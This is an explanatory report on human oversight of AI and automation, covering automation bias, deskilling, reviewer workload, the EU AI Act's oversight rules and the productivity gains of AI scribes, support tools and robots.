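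With an approval rate of 76.4% per message, about 93% of ten-message chats would need at least one larger edit, assuming each draft's approval is independent of the others (1 − 0.764^10). Many of the edits may have been matters of taste, so these chats wouldn't necessarily have harmed the pupil's learning if left uncorrected.

Pupils in the supervised chats learned at least as much as those with human tutors on every measure. They solved 66.2% of the first problems on a new topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had chatted with a human tutor. The trial included only 165 pupils, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points could easily be much smaller or larger in another trial. Google and Eedi ran the trial and have a commercial interest in the result.

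A tutor checked every message, so the trial shows what LearnLM and a tutor can achieve together. To measure how much the checking contributed, the researchers would need to compare these pupils with others who received unedited drafts. The approval rate also doesn't show how carefully the tutors read. A tutor with a pupil waiting may let a mediocre message through. Researchers could test for this by planting a few wrong or unhelpful drafts, as Dratsch and colleagues did with suggestions for radiologists.

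### How the corrections compare

| Setting | What people corrected | What they could check it against | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social work notes | Invented statements, wrong names, irrelevant details and tone | Their memory of the visit and, until its deletion, the recording | From two minutes to as long as the tool had saved |
| Hotline risk scores | The decision that a wrong score suggested | The call and the family's records | Until the screener made a recommendation |
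| Tutoring messages | Mainly the way the message taught | Their knowledge of maths and the pupil's replies | While the pupil waited |

The tutors had the least time, but their checks were the easiest to do quickly. Each message was short, the pupil's last reply was on the screen, and a maths teacher can usually spot a wrong step without looking anything up. A social worker can take longer over a draft, but a delay makes the check less reliable because memories of the visit fade. Reading the draft straight after the visit might catch more errors than reading it more carefully days later.

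The corrections also differed in whether they could improve the tool's later output. Morgan says that Magic Notes adapts to a social worker's style if they rewrite the draft inside the tool. It can't learn from changes they make after pasting the draft into the case system. In Allegheny County, a screener who overrode a wrong score protected one family from a bad decision, but the software kept miscalculating other families' scores. Regularly reviewing the scores that screeners overrode most often might have exposed the fault sooner.

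## When does human oversight fail?

Human oversight fails when the person overseeing a system doesn't notice its error, doesn't know better than the system, or lacks the time, the authority or a working control to correct it. A human agent at Waymo gave the wrong answer about a school bus, and Penda's clinicians adopted at least part of an AI's harmful advice in more than half of the visits where it appeared. Allegheny County's hotline screeners, however, could resist a faulty risk score because they could look up the family's records.

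Suppose each of these conditions holds for 90% of a system's errors, independently of the others. The person then corrects about 59% of the errors (0.9⁵). If the work is so dull that the person notices 30% of the errors, they correct only about 20%. Perfect knowledge, time, authority and controls would raise that only to 30%, so an organisation usually gains most by improving the weakest condition.

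### How each condition fails

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates them with real cases. One assumption is that overseers are in a fit state to do the job. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it.

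A person who notices an odd output still needs grounds for rejecting it. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors. According to the EDPS, many oncologists lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system confidently. An explanation from the system doesn't always help. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

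Advisers at Poland's employment service lacked the time and authority to correct an algorithm's decisions. From 2014 to 2019, the service used the algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

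An employer can also give overseers a reason not to use their authority. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many went out without a proper check. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested a similar conflict of interest in a 2025 study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

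Finally, oversight can fail because the override doesn't work. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Before the second of two fatal crashes, in March 2019, the pilots diagnosed the problem and used the official override, a pair of switches that stopped MCAS from moving the tail. They then had to adjust the tail with a hand wheel, but reported that this did not work, and they could not regain control.

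### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the work left to humans more difficult. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, who had to watch the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong.

As a robot becomes more reliable, its operator gets less practice at handling problems. Suppose a robot packs 500 orders a day and needs help with one in 50, so its operator deals with ten problems a day. If the robot improves until it needs help with one order in 5,000, the operator deals with one problem every ten days. The remaining problems are also likely to be unusual, because developers tend to fix common faults first.

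Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a process may become a beginner again. In industrial plants, skilled operators could move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves repeatedly. An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

The operator also has to understand what is happening. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A remote operator who connects to a robot in trouble has only seconds to do the same.

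If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person monitoring it can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her argument is strongest where the person and the computer have the same information. It applies much less to a social worker who was at the visit and can remember what the client said.

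Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. General-purpose language models often fail in ways that are hard to notice, such as inventing a sentence in a case note that reads as smoothly as a true one.

She therefore thought that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training. The automated plants of her day still benefited from operators who had learned to run them by hand, and she doubted that the next generation would have those skills. Councils could face the same problem with social workers who have always started from an AI draft.

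### Fading attention and automation bias

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small jumps and report its rare double jumps. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge cites this research for her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim is stronger than the experiments support, since people still noticed many of the signals, but even a partial decline matters when a missed signal could be a child in the road.

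Requiring people to record what they see doesn't guarantee attention. Bainbridge noted that operators can write readings in a log without taking them in. A social worker can likewise tick a box to confirm that a draft is accurate without reading it. Bainbridge preferred automatic alarms for rare faults, but somebody must then notice when an alarm fails. The same problem arises when a robot's failure detector misses a mistake.

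Automation bias can mislead even an attentive person, as it did in Qazi and colleagues' trial of flawed advice from ChatGPT-4o. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, and each worked through six written cases. Half of the physicians received advice with planted errors on three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only error-free advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the bad advice lowered the average score on those cases by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small and used written cases, so the effect in a clinic could be quite different in size.

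Outside an experiment, automation bias is hard to distinguish from justified agreement. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. If the recommendations were right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would also agree with 95% of them. To tell automation bias from justified agreement, the auditors would need to know how often officers agreed when the system was wrong.

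### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

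The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have come to rely on the markings and so searched less actively without them. In a separate eye-tracking study, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI.

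The Polish study was observational, however, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%, and sedation became more common. The researchers adjusted for several differences but couldn't rule out others. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone had made the doctors worse.

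A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
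|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors work without AI again. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on a tool that had not improved their results.

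The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. It had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors had up to two years of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Doctors also judged polyp size by eye. Together, the two studies make temporary loss of skill plausible, but don't establish how common or serious it is.

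Whether a loss of skill harms patients depends on how often the AI is available. Zhou cites a 2024 review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, and having relied on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, patients benefit overall as long as it is on for more than 43% of colonoscopies. The two figures come from different doctors and countries, so this is only an illustration. A hospital that loses its AI system for a month could still have worse results that month than if it had never bought one.

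### When are people and AI worse together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT analysed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

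In two experiments, combining human and AI judgment improved on the AI's accuracy when people were better at the task alone, and reduced it when the AI was better. In the first, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In the second, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The participants who were better at the task were apparently also better at telling when to trust the AI.

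Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy on decisions, but they did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, though. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used less capable AI than people use now.

As AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer can do more harm. Suppose a system gets 990 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer catches five of the ten errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct outputs, or about 20. Errors rise from 10 to 25. The review is still worthwhile if each error it prevents would have done more than four times as much harm as each error it adds. This may be true when the system's mistakes are dangerous and the reviewer's mistakes only cause delay.

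The later synthesis of 44 colonoscopy trials makes a different comparison, between doctors who have AI and doctors who don't. An AI system can't perform a colonoscopy alone, and much physical work and work with people likewise can't be done without a person. The benefit of AI may be smaller in everyday practice than in trials. Pedersen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that found no significant effect of AI on adenoma detection.

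### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

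One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the airline and the manufacturer had shaped their training and the moment they took over. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

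The Uber driver could have been watching the road, so the company's failings don't excuse hers entirely. If overseers were never responsible for anything, they would have less reason to pay attention. Elish's argument is stronger as a case for matching responsibility to control. Under that principle, a social worker who has time to read a draft but only skims it is responsible for the result, and a council that allows two minutes per draft shares responsibility with the social worker.

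In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argues that the evidence shows people are unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies therefore give officials and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. A government can answer criticism of an unreliable system by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

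Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. The EDPS shares part of his concern. It says it is a mistake to assume that human oversight can make up for a system's defects, and warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes.

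### When does oversight work?

Green's evidence is consistent with oversight working in some cases. The Allegheny screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and people who identified birds with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In both cases, people had information or skill that the system lacked. Weave's remote staff have an even easier job because they can see a crooked fold and redo it.

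Oversight is most likely to work when errors are visible, the person has independent knowledge, and a correction can still prevent the harm. It is least likely to work when a person has to watch a reliable system for a rare, fast or well-hidden failure. Bainbridge recommended an automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

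Oversight also depends on the system staying within its authorised scope, because people can't stop an action they don't know it can take.

### What does Article 14 of the EU's AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the summary in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although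 the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains little about technical design and leaves developers to choose suitable measures. The Act also doesn't specify how effective oversight has to be. Awareness of automation bias is a weak standard on its own, since bad advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained in AI.

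These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education, essential public services and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices.

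Even then, many of the systems described so far may fall outside Article 14. The 2026 changes move machinery, which includes many robots, out of the full high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the existing safety requirements in the separate law on machinery still apply, and that a later act is to add requirements for high-risk AI to that law. People who use AI privately at home have no duty to oversee it. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, and Lauber-Rönsberg asks how regulators should interpret this. A supplier might argue that drafting a social worker's note is only preparation, even though the draft can shape the final record.

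### Which remedies help?

A seeded error is a mistake that an organisation plants to see whether reviewers catch it. In airport security, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep people alert, but doesn't say how much it improves detection of real threats.

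Seeding also measures reviewers' performance. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. The estimate is only useful if the seeded errors resemble real ones. A wrong name is easier to spot than a subtle change in what a client said, so a council that planted only wrong names would overestimate its reviewers. Any council that seeds errors would also have to remove the ones reviewers missed before the notes reached clients' files.

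Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling reviewers in advance that some errors are tests and revealing each test straight afterwards.

Another remedy is to have the person make an independent judgement before seeing the AI's output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The methods reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions compared with showing an explanation alone, but people liked them less. They also don't fully prevent errors, since the 46 physicians in the 2026 experiment sometimes abandoned a right first answer after seeing a wrong one from the model.

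Having a person make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer suits short decisions, such as how urgent a referral is, and keeps them practising the skill. It makes little sense for case notes, because a social worker who has already written the whole note no longer needs the AI's draft. A council could instead ask the social worker for three or four key observations before showing them the draft. This would take a minute or two and give them something to check the draft against.

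Rotation helps with fading attention, but each new person has to get to know the situation. Suppose this takes 15 minutes, and the person can then watch well for 30. If each newcomer overlaps with the previous person for those 15 minutes, every post needs 1.5 people on average. That may be reasonable for a control room where a fault could kill someone, but is probably too expensive for a laundry robot. Staff who only answer separate requests don't need frequent rotation.

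Workload limits are easier to justify, because reviewers can't check carefully without enough time. If a careful check takes four minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on checks, they can handle 90 drafts a day. With 200 drafts, they could spend 1.8 minutes on each or check 45% of them properly. The organisation can hire more reviewers, produce fewer drafts, or decide openly which ones will go unchecked. The EDPS suggests reviewing more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases while keeping the sample representative of different groups of people.

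None of these measures maintains the skills a person needs to take over. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI and track each doctor's detection rate. This would reveal a loss of skill before the system broke down, but doctors might be slightly more likely to miss an adenoma in the patients they examined without AI.

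## What productivity gains should be expected?

Human review uses up part of the time that an AI system saves. When AI drafts a document and a person checks it, the average time is

time with AI = drafting + review + chance of a redo × length of the redo

In an invented example, a social worker takes 30 minutes to write a case note. An AI tool drafts the note in 2 minutes, and she checks it in 8. One draft in ten is so poor that she spends another 20 minutes rewriting it. The average time per note is 2 + 8 + (10% × 20) = 12 minutes, so the tool saves an average of 18 minutes per note.

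But the note is only part of the job. If the whole case takes 120 minutes, including the visit and the phone calls, the tool saves 15% of that time. Even if the note took no time, the saving would be only 25%.

Most of the remaining 12 minutes is review. Either instant drafting or drafts that never needed redoing would raise the saving on the whole case from 15% to about 17%. Halving the review time would raise it to 18%. If the social worker filed every draft unread, she would save 23%, but the formula leaves out the harm from uncorrected errors.

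### AI scribes in medicine

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of taking notes. Over two months, doctors using a scribe called Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). For doctors using Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the reduction was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, according to HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits*.

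The doctors used the scribes in about a third of visits. If the whole 9.5% saving came from the 29.5% of visits with Nabla, the saving in those visits was about 32%. But doctors may have picked the visits where they expected the most help, so using Nabla in every visit might not triple the benefit.

A second randomised trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), found a clearer saving. Sixty-six clinicians at the University of Wisconsin received an AI scribe called Abridge in three waves. With a few extreme readings removed, their time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, but that result was not statistically significant. Only clinicians willing to use the tool could join, and they typically used it for 71% of their notes.

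*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five US medical centres with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 minutes (10%) less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. They also saw about half a patient (1.7%) more per week. At most of the centres clinicians chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Still, the result is close to Wisconsin's. A clinic that introduces a scribe of this generation should probably expect to save 15 to 20 minutes per clinician per day, or 3–4% of an eight-hour day.

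Simulations can suggest much larger productivity gains than real clinics should expect. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians in simulated primary care visits spent 69.1% less time on documentation when they used an AI scribe. In a real clinic, some clinicians don't use the tool, and those who do are responsible for the contents of a real patient's note.

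Clinicians' impressions of how much time AI saves them are also unreliable. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes save more time for high-documenting physicians* describes a study in which 86.5% of physicians felt that a scribe had saved them time, but this feeling was not strongly associated with the time actually saved. The reports of the British social workers who told interviewers that AI had halved their time on documents may be unreliable too.

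### Where does the saved time go?

Clinicians may spend the saved time on the patient in front of them. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore during 169 consultations. With a scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. The share of time with eye contact rose from 70% to 77%. Patients may value that, although counting visits per day would not capture it. Similarly, Penda's AI Consult made visits about three minutes longer, but the notes got better.

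Forecasts that turn every saved minute into another appointment are likely to be too high. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH-led trial of AI-scribe technology shows transformative benefits* projects that, with 11,055 clinicians using scribes, emergency departments in England could provide 9,259 extra consultations a day. That is about 0.8 extra consultations per clinician per day, whereas Rotenstein and colleagues measured about 0.5 per week. Some of this difference could be because emergency departments have a queue of patients while outpatient clinics have fixed appointments, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

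Some of the work may also move to other people. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports on a study in which AI scribes modestly reduced writing time but made the notes longer. If six colleagues each spend one more minute reading a longer note, they lose six minutes in total, a third of the 18 minutes saved in the invented example.

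A programme in Massachusetts shifted the review of AI drafts to human scribes working remotely, who finalised each one, according to I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025). Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid Ambient Documentation Decreases After-Hours Work, Note Delays for Physicians* reports that physicians' after-hours work fell by nearly 42%. To calculate the overall saving, the hospital would have to subtract the scribes' paid hours.

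At clinics that already employ human scribes, AI may save money without saving doctors any time. In one emergency department described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. But human scribes cost far more. Afshar and Baumann report that after a Wisconsin health system adopted AI more widely, the number of its clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

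### Passing on know-how in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI tool at different times. The tool suggested replies during customer chats, and agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour worked on average. This figure already includes the time they spent reading suggestions and rejecting bad ones.

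Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better at the job. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) estimated the productivity gain for new and less skilled agents at 34% and found evidence that the tool spread the best agents' methods to everyone else.

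A tool like this can therefore pass on some knowledge that nobody has written down. A new agent doesn't need an expert to explain how to calm an angry customer, because the tool suggests something similar to what the expert would have typed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems. Agents already know how to solve common problems, and the tool has too few examples of very rare ones to learn from.

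The tool can most easily pass on local knowledge that recurs in many conversations, such as a fault that affects one model of printer. A fact about a single client appears too rarely for the tool to learn it. The tool also needs good examples, and if the best agents start to copy its suggestions and their work gets slightly worse, later versions will have poorer examples to learn from. An employer could guard against this by having its best agents handle some chats without the tool.

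### What would a useful measurement of robots look like?

The productivity evidence for general-purpose robots is much weaker. Physical Intelligence, Weave and Ultra claim gains from their own systems, but none of their figures gives output per paid hour, cost per task or the cost of supervision.

A buyer needs all of those because they can lead to different conclusions. In an example with invented prices and speeds, a worker packs 60 orders an hour and costs $25 an hour. A robot packs 40 and costs $8 an hour to own and maintain, plus its share of a remote operator who also costs $25 an hour.

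| Who packs the orders | Orders per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 60 | $25.00 | $0.42 |
| Robot that needs 50% of an operator | 40 | $20.50 | $0.51 |
| Robot that needs 6% of an operator | 40 | $9.50 | $0.24 |
| Robot that needs 3% of an operator | 40 | $8.75 | $0.22 |

At these prices, the robot is cheaper than the worker only if it needs less than about 35% of an operator's time. Ultra's 96.4% autonomy would imply 6% if its operators were busy 60% of the time. At 6%, the company packs about 667 orders per operator hour. A supplier could truthfully advertise this as 11 times the worker's output, but the cost per order falls by only 43% because the company also has to pay for the robot.

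Once supervision is this cheap, reducing it further saves less than making the robot faster. Cutting the operator's share from 6% to 3% lowers the cost per order by 8%, while making the robot 25% faster lowers it by 20%.

Mistakes that nobody catches can matter more than either. If, in every 50 orders, the robot sends out one more wrong order than the worker does, and each costs $10 to fix, the extra cost is 20 cents per order, which is more than the 18 cents the company saves by using a robot at 6% supervision. An independent study would therefore need to count customers' returns as well as time the robots and their operators.

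### How large could the effect on the whole economy be?

Another common way economists estimate AI's effect on productivity is to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, as Acemoglu (2025) does in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. For example, a 15% saving on tasks that make up 4.4% of the economy would raise productivity by 0.66%.

That is also his upper estimate for the next ten years, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The estimate is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP growth as 1.1–1.6% over the decade. By June 2026 he put the productivity gain at roughly 0.55%, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’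 AI discourse* (2026).

Acemoglu argues for caution partly because the first productivity studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, he argues, the right decision depends on the context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from (abstract of an early version of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024). Social work often has both difficulties.

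Other economists give higher estimates. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1. Over ten years, 0.7 points a year comes to about 7%. Goldman Sachs also predicted a 7% rise in 2023, though in global GDP, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Daron Acemoglu expects only a tiny macroeconomic impact of AI* (2025).

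By Acemoglu's method, a 7% gain would require, for example, a 35% saving on a fifth of all tasks. The scribe trials found far smaller savings, but AI systems have improved since then and could affect many more tasks. His method counts physical work only as far as the estimates of affected tasks do. Those estimates mainly describe software such as language models, so good household or warehouse robots would add to his total.

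The method has no separate term for oversight, so forecasters have to subtract its cost from the cost saving. In the invented example, the tool cuts the time for a note by 60%, from 30 minutes to 12. A forecaster who counted only the 2 minutes of drafting would put the saving at 93%.

### The bottleneck argument

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford argue that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the benefits of those it can. In their model, output depends on many tasks that all have to be done, which they call weak links. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, total output is

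Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and Jones and Tonetti set it below 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Suppose there are four tasks, each at level 4, so total output is 1. If machines could do an infinite amount of one task while the others stayed the same, output would rise to only 1.33. If they could do an infinite amount of two tasks, output would reach 2, and with three it would reach 4.

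The same arithmetic applies to the invented case note. Notes take up a quarter of the social worker's time, so if they took none, she could handle a third more cases. Visits and phone calls would then limit her caseload.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed to past growth and use the results to simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. This happens only when machines can do the last of the tasks that people were still doing.

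These numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their March 2026 draft preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they describe as heroic. Critics also dispute how long the bottlenecks will last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario that the post attributes to Jones has growth of 13% by then.

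The model doesn't separate physical work from work with people. It assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks at which human labour is most expensive for what it produces. In slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti link this to Moravec's paradox, which suggests that work relying on sight and touch will tend to stay with people longer. The new robots test that prediction, because companies are now trying to automate cheap manual work such as folding laundry.

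Oversight can be a weak link. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, so a packing robot with a remote operator involves two tasks, packing and rescuing the robot. If each robot needs 6% of an operator's time, one operator can support at most about 17 robots, however cheap or fast the robots become. The limit rises to about 33 if each robot needs 3%, and it disappears only if the robots need no help.

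### Why the gains may arrive late

Businesses often have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. In a talk reproduced by the blog survival8 (2026), Jones points out that factories with steam engines used one central shaft to drive their machines. Electric motors could go anywhere in the building, but factories had to change their layout to benefit, which took decades.

Clinics face a smaller version of the same problem. If a scribe saves 16 minutes a day, but only a minute or two after each patient, no single gap is long enough for another appointment. The clinic would have to shorten every appointment slightly, which patients and staff may oppose.

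People also take time to start using a new tool, and some never do. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that about 15% of the UCLA doctors who received a scribe never used it. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes per eight hours of patient care, compared with 16 for all adopters. Training could bring more people up to that level, unless the frequent users are those whose work suits the tool best. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases the speed of adoption in its forecast on how earlier technologies, such as the commercial web and cloud computing, spread.

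Liability gives organisations a reason to keep paying for review even after a system becomes quite accurate. If reviewing a note takes a professional eight minutes and costs $8, and a serious error costs $10,000 in compensation and repairs, skipping review saves money only if it lets through fewer than one extra serious error in 1,250 notes. An organisation can't know whether the error rate is that low until it has checked several thousand notes. Even then, it may keep reviewing every note, because a court could blame it for having stopped.

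### Why they may come fast

Robots and software can share what they learn much faster than people can. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 robots has a fault that needs a ten-second rescue by an operator once a day. One software update that fixes the fault saves about 2.8 hours of operator time a day. A company that wanted 1,000 workers to change a habit would have to train every one of them.

This speed is greatest for problems that many sites share, so supervision should fall quickly at first and then more slowly as more of the remaining questions are local. Afshar and Baumann also warn of a risk from updates: a supplier can change its scribe without notice, so a hospital can't assume that the tool it tested in week 2 works the same way in week 15. Their team therefore kept monitoring for unexpected changes, work that continues even when the tool improves.

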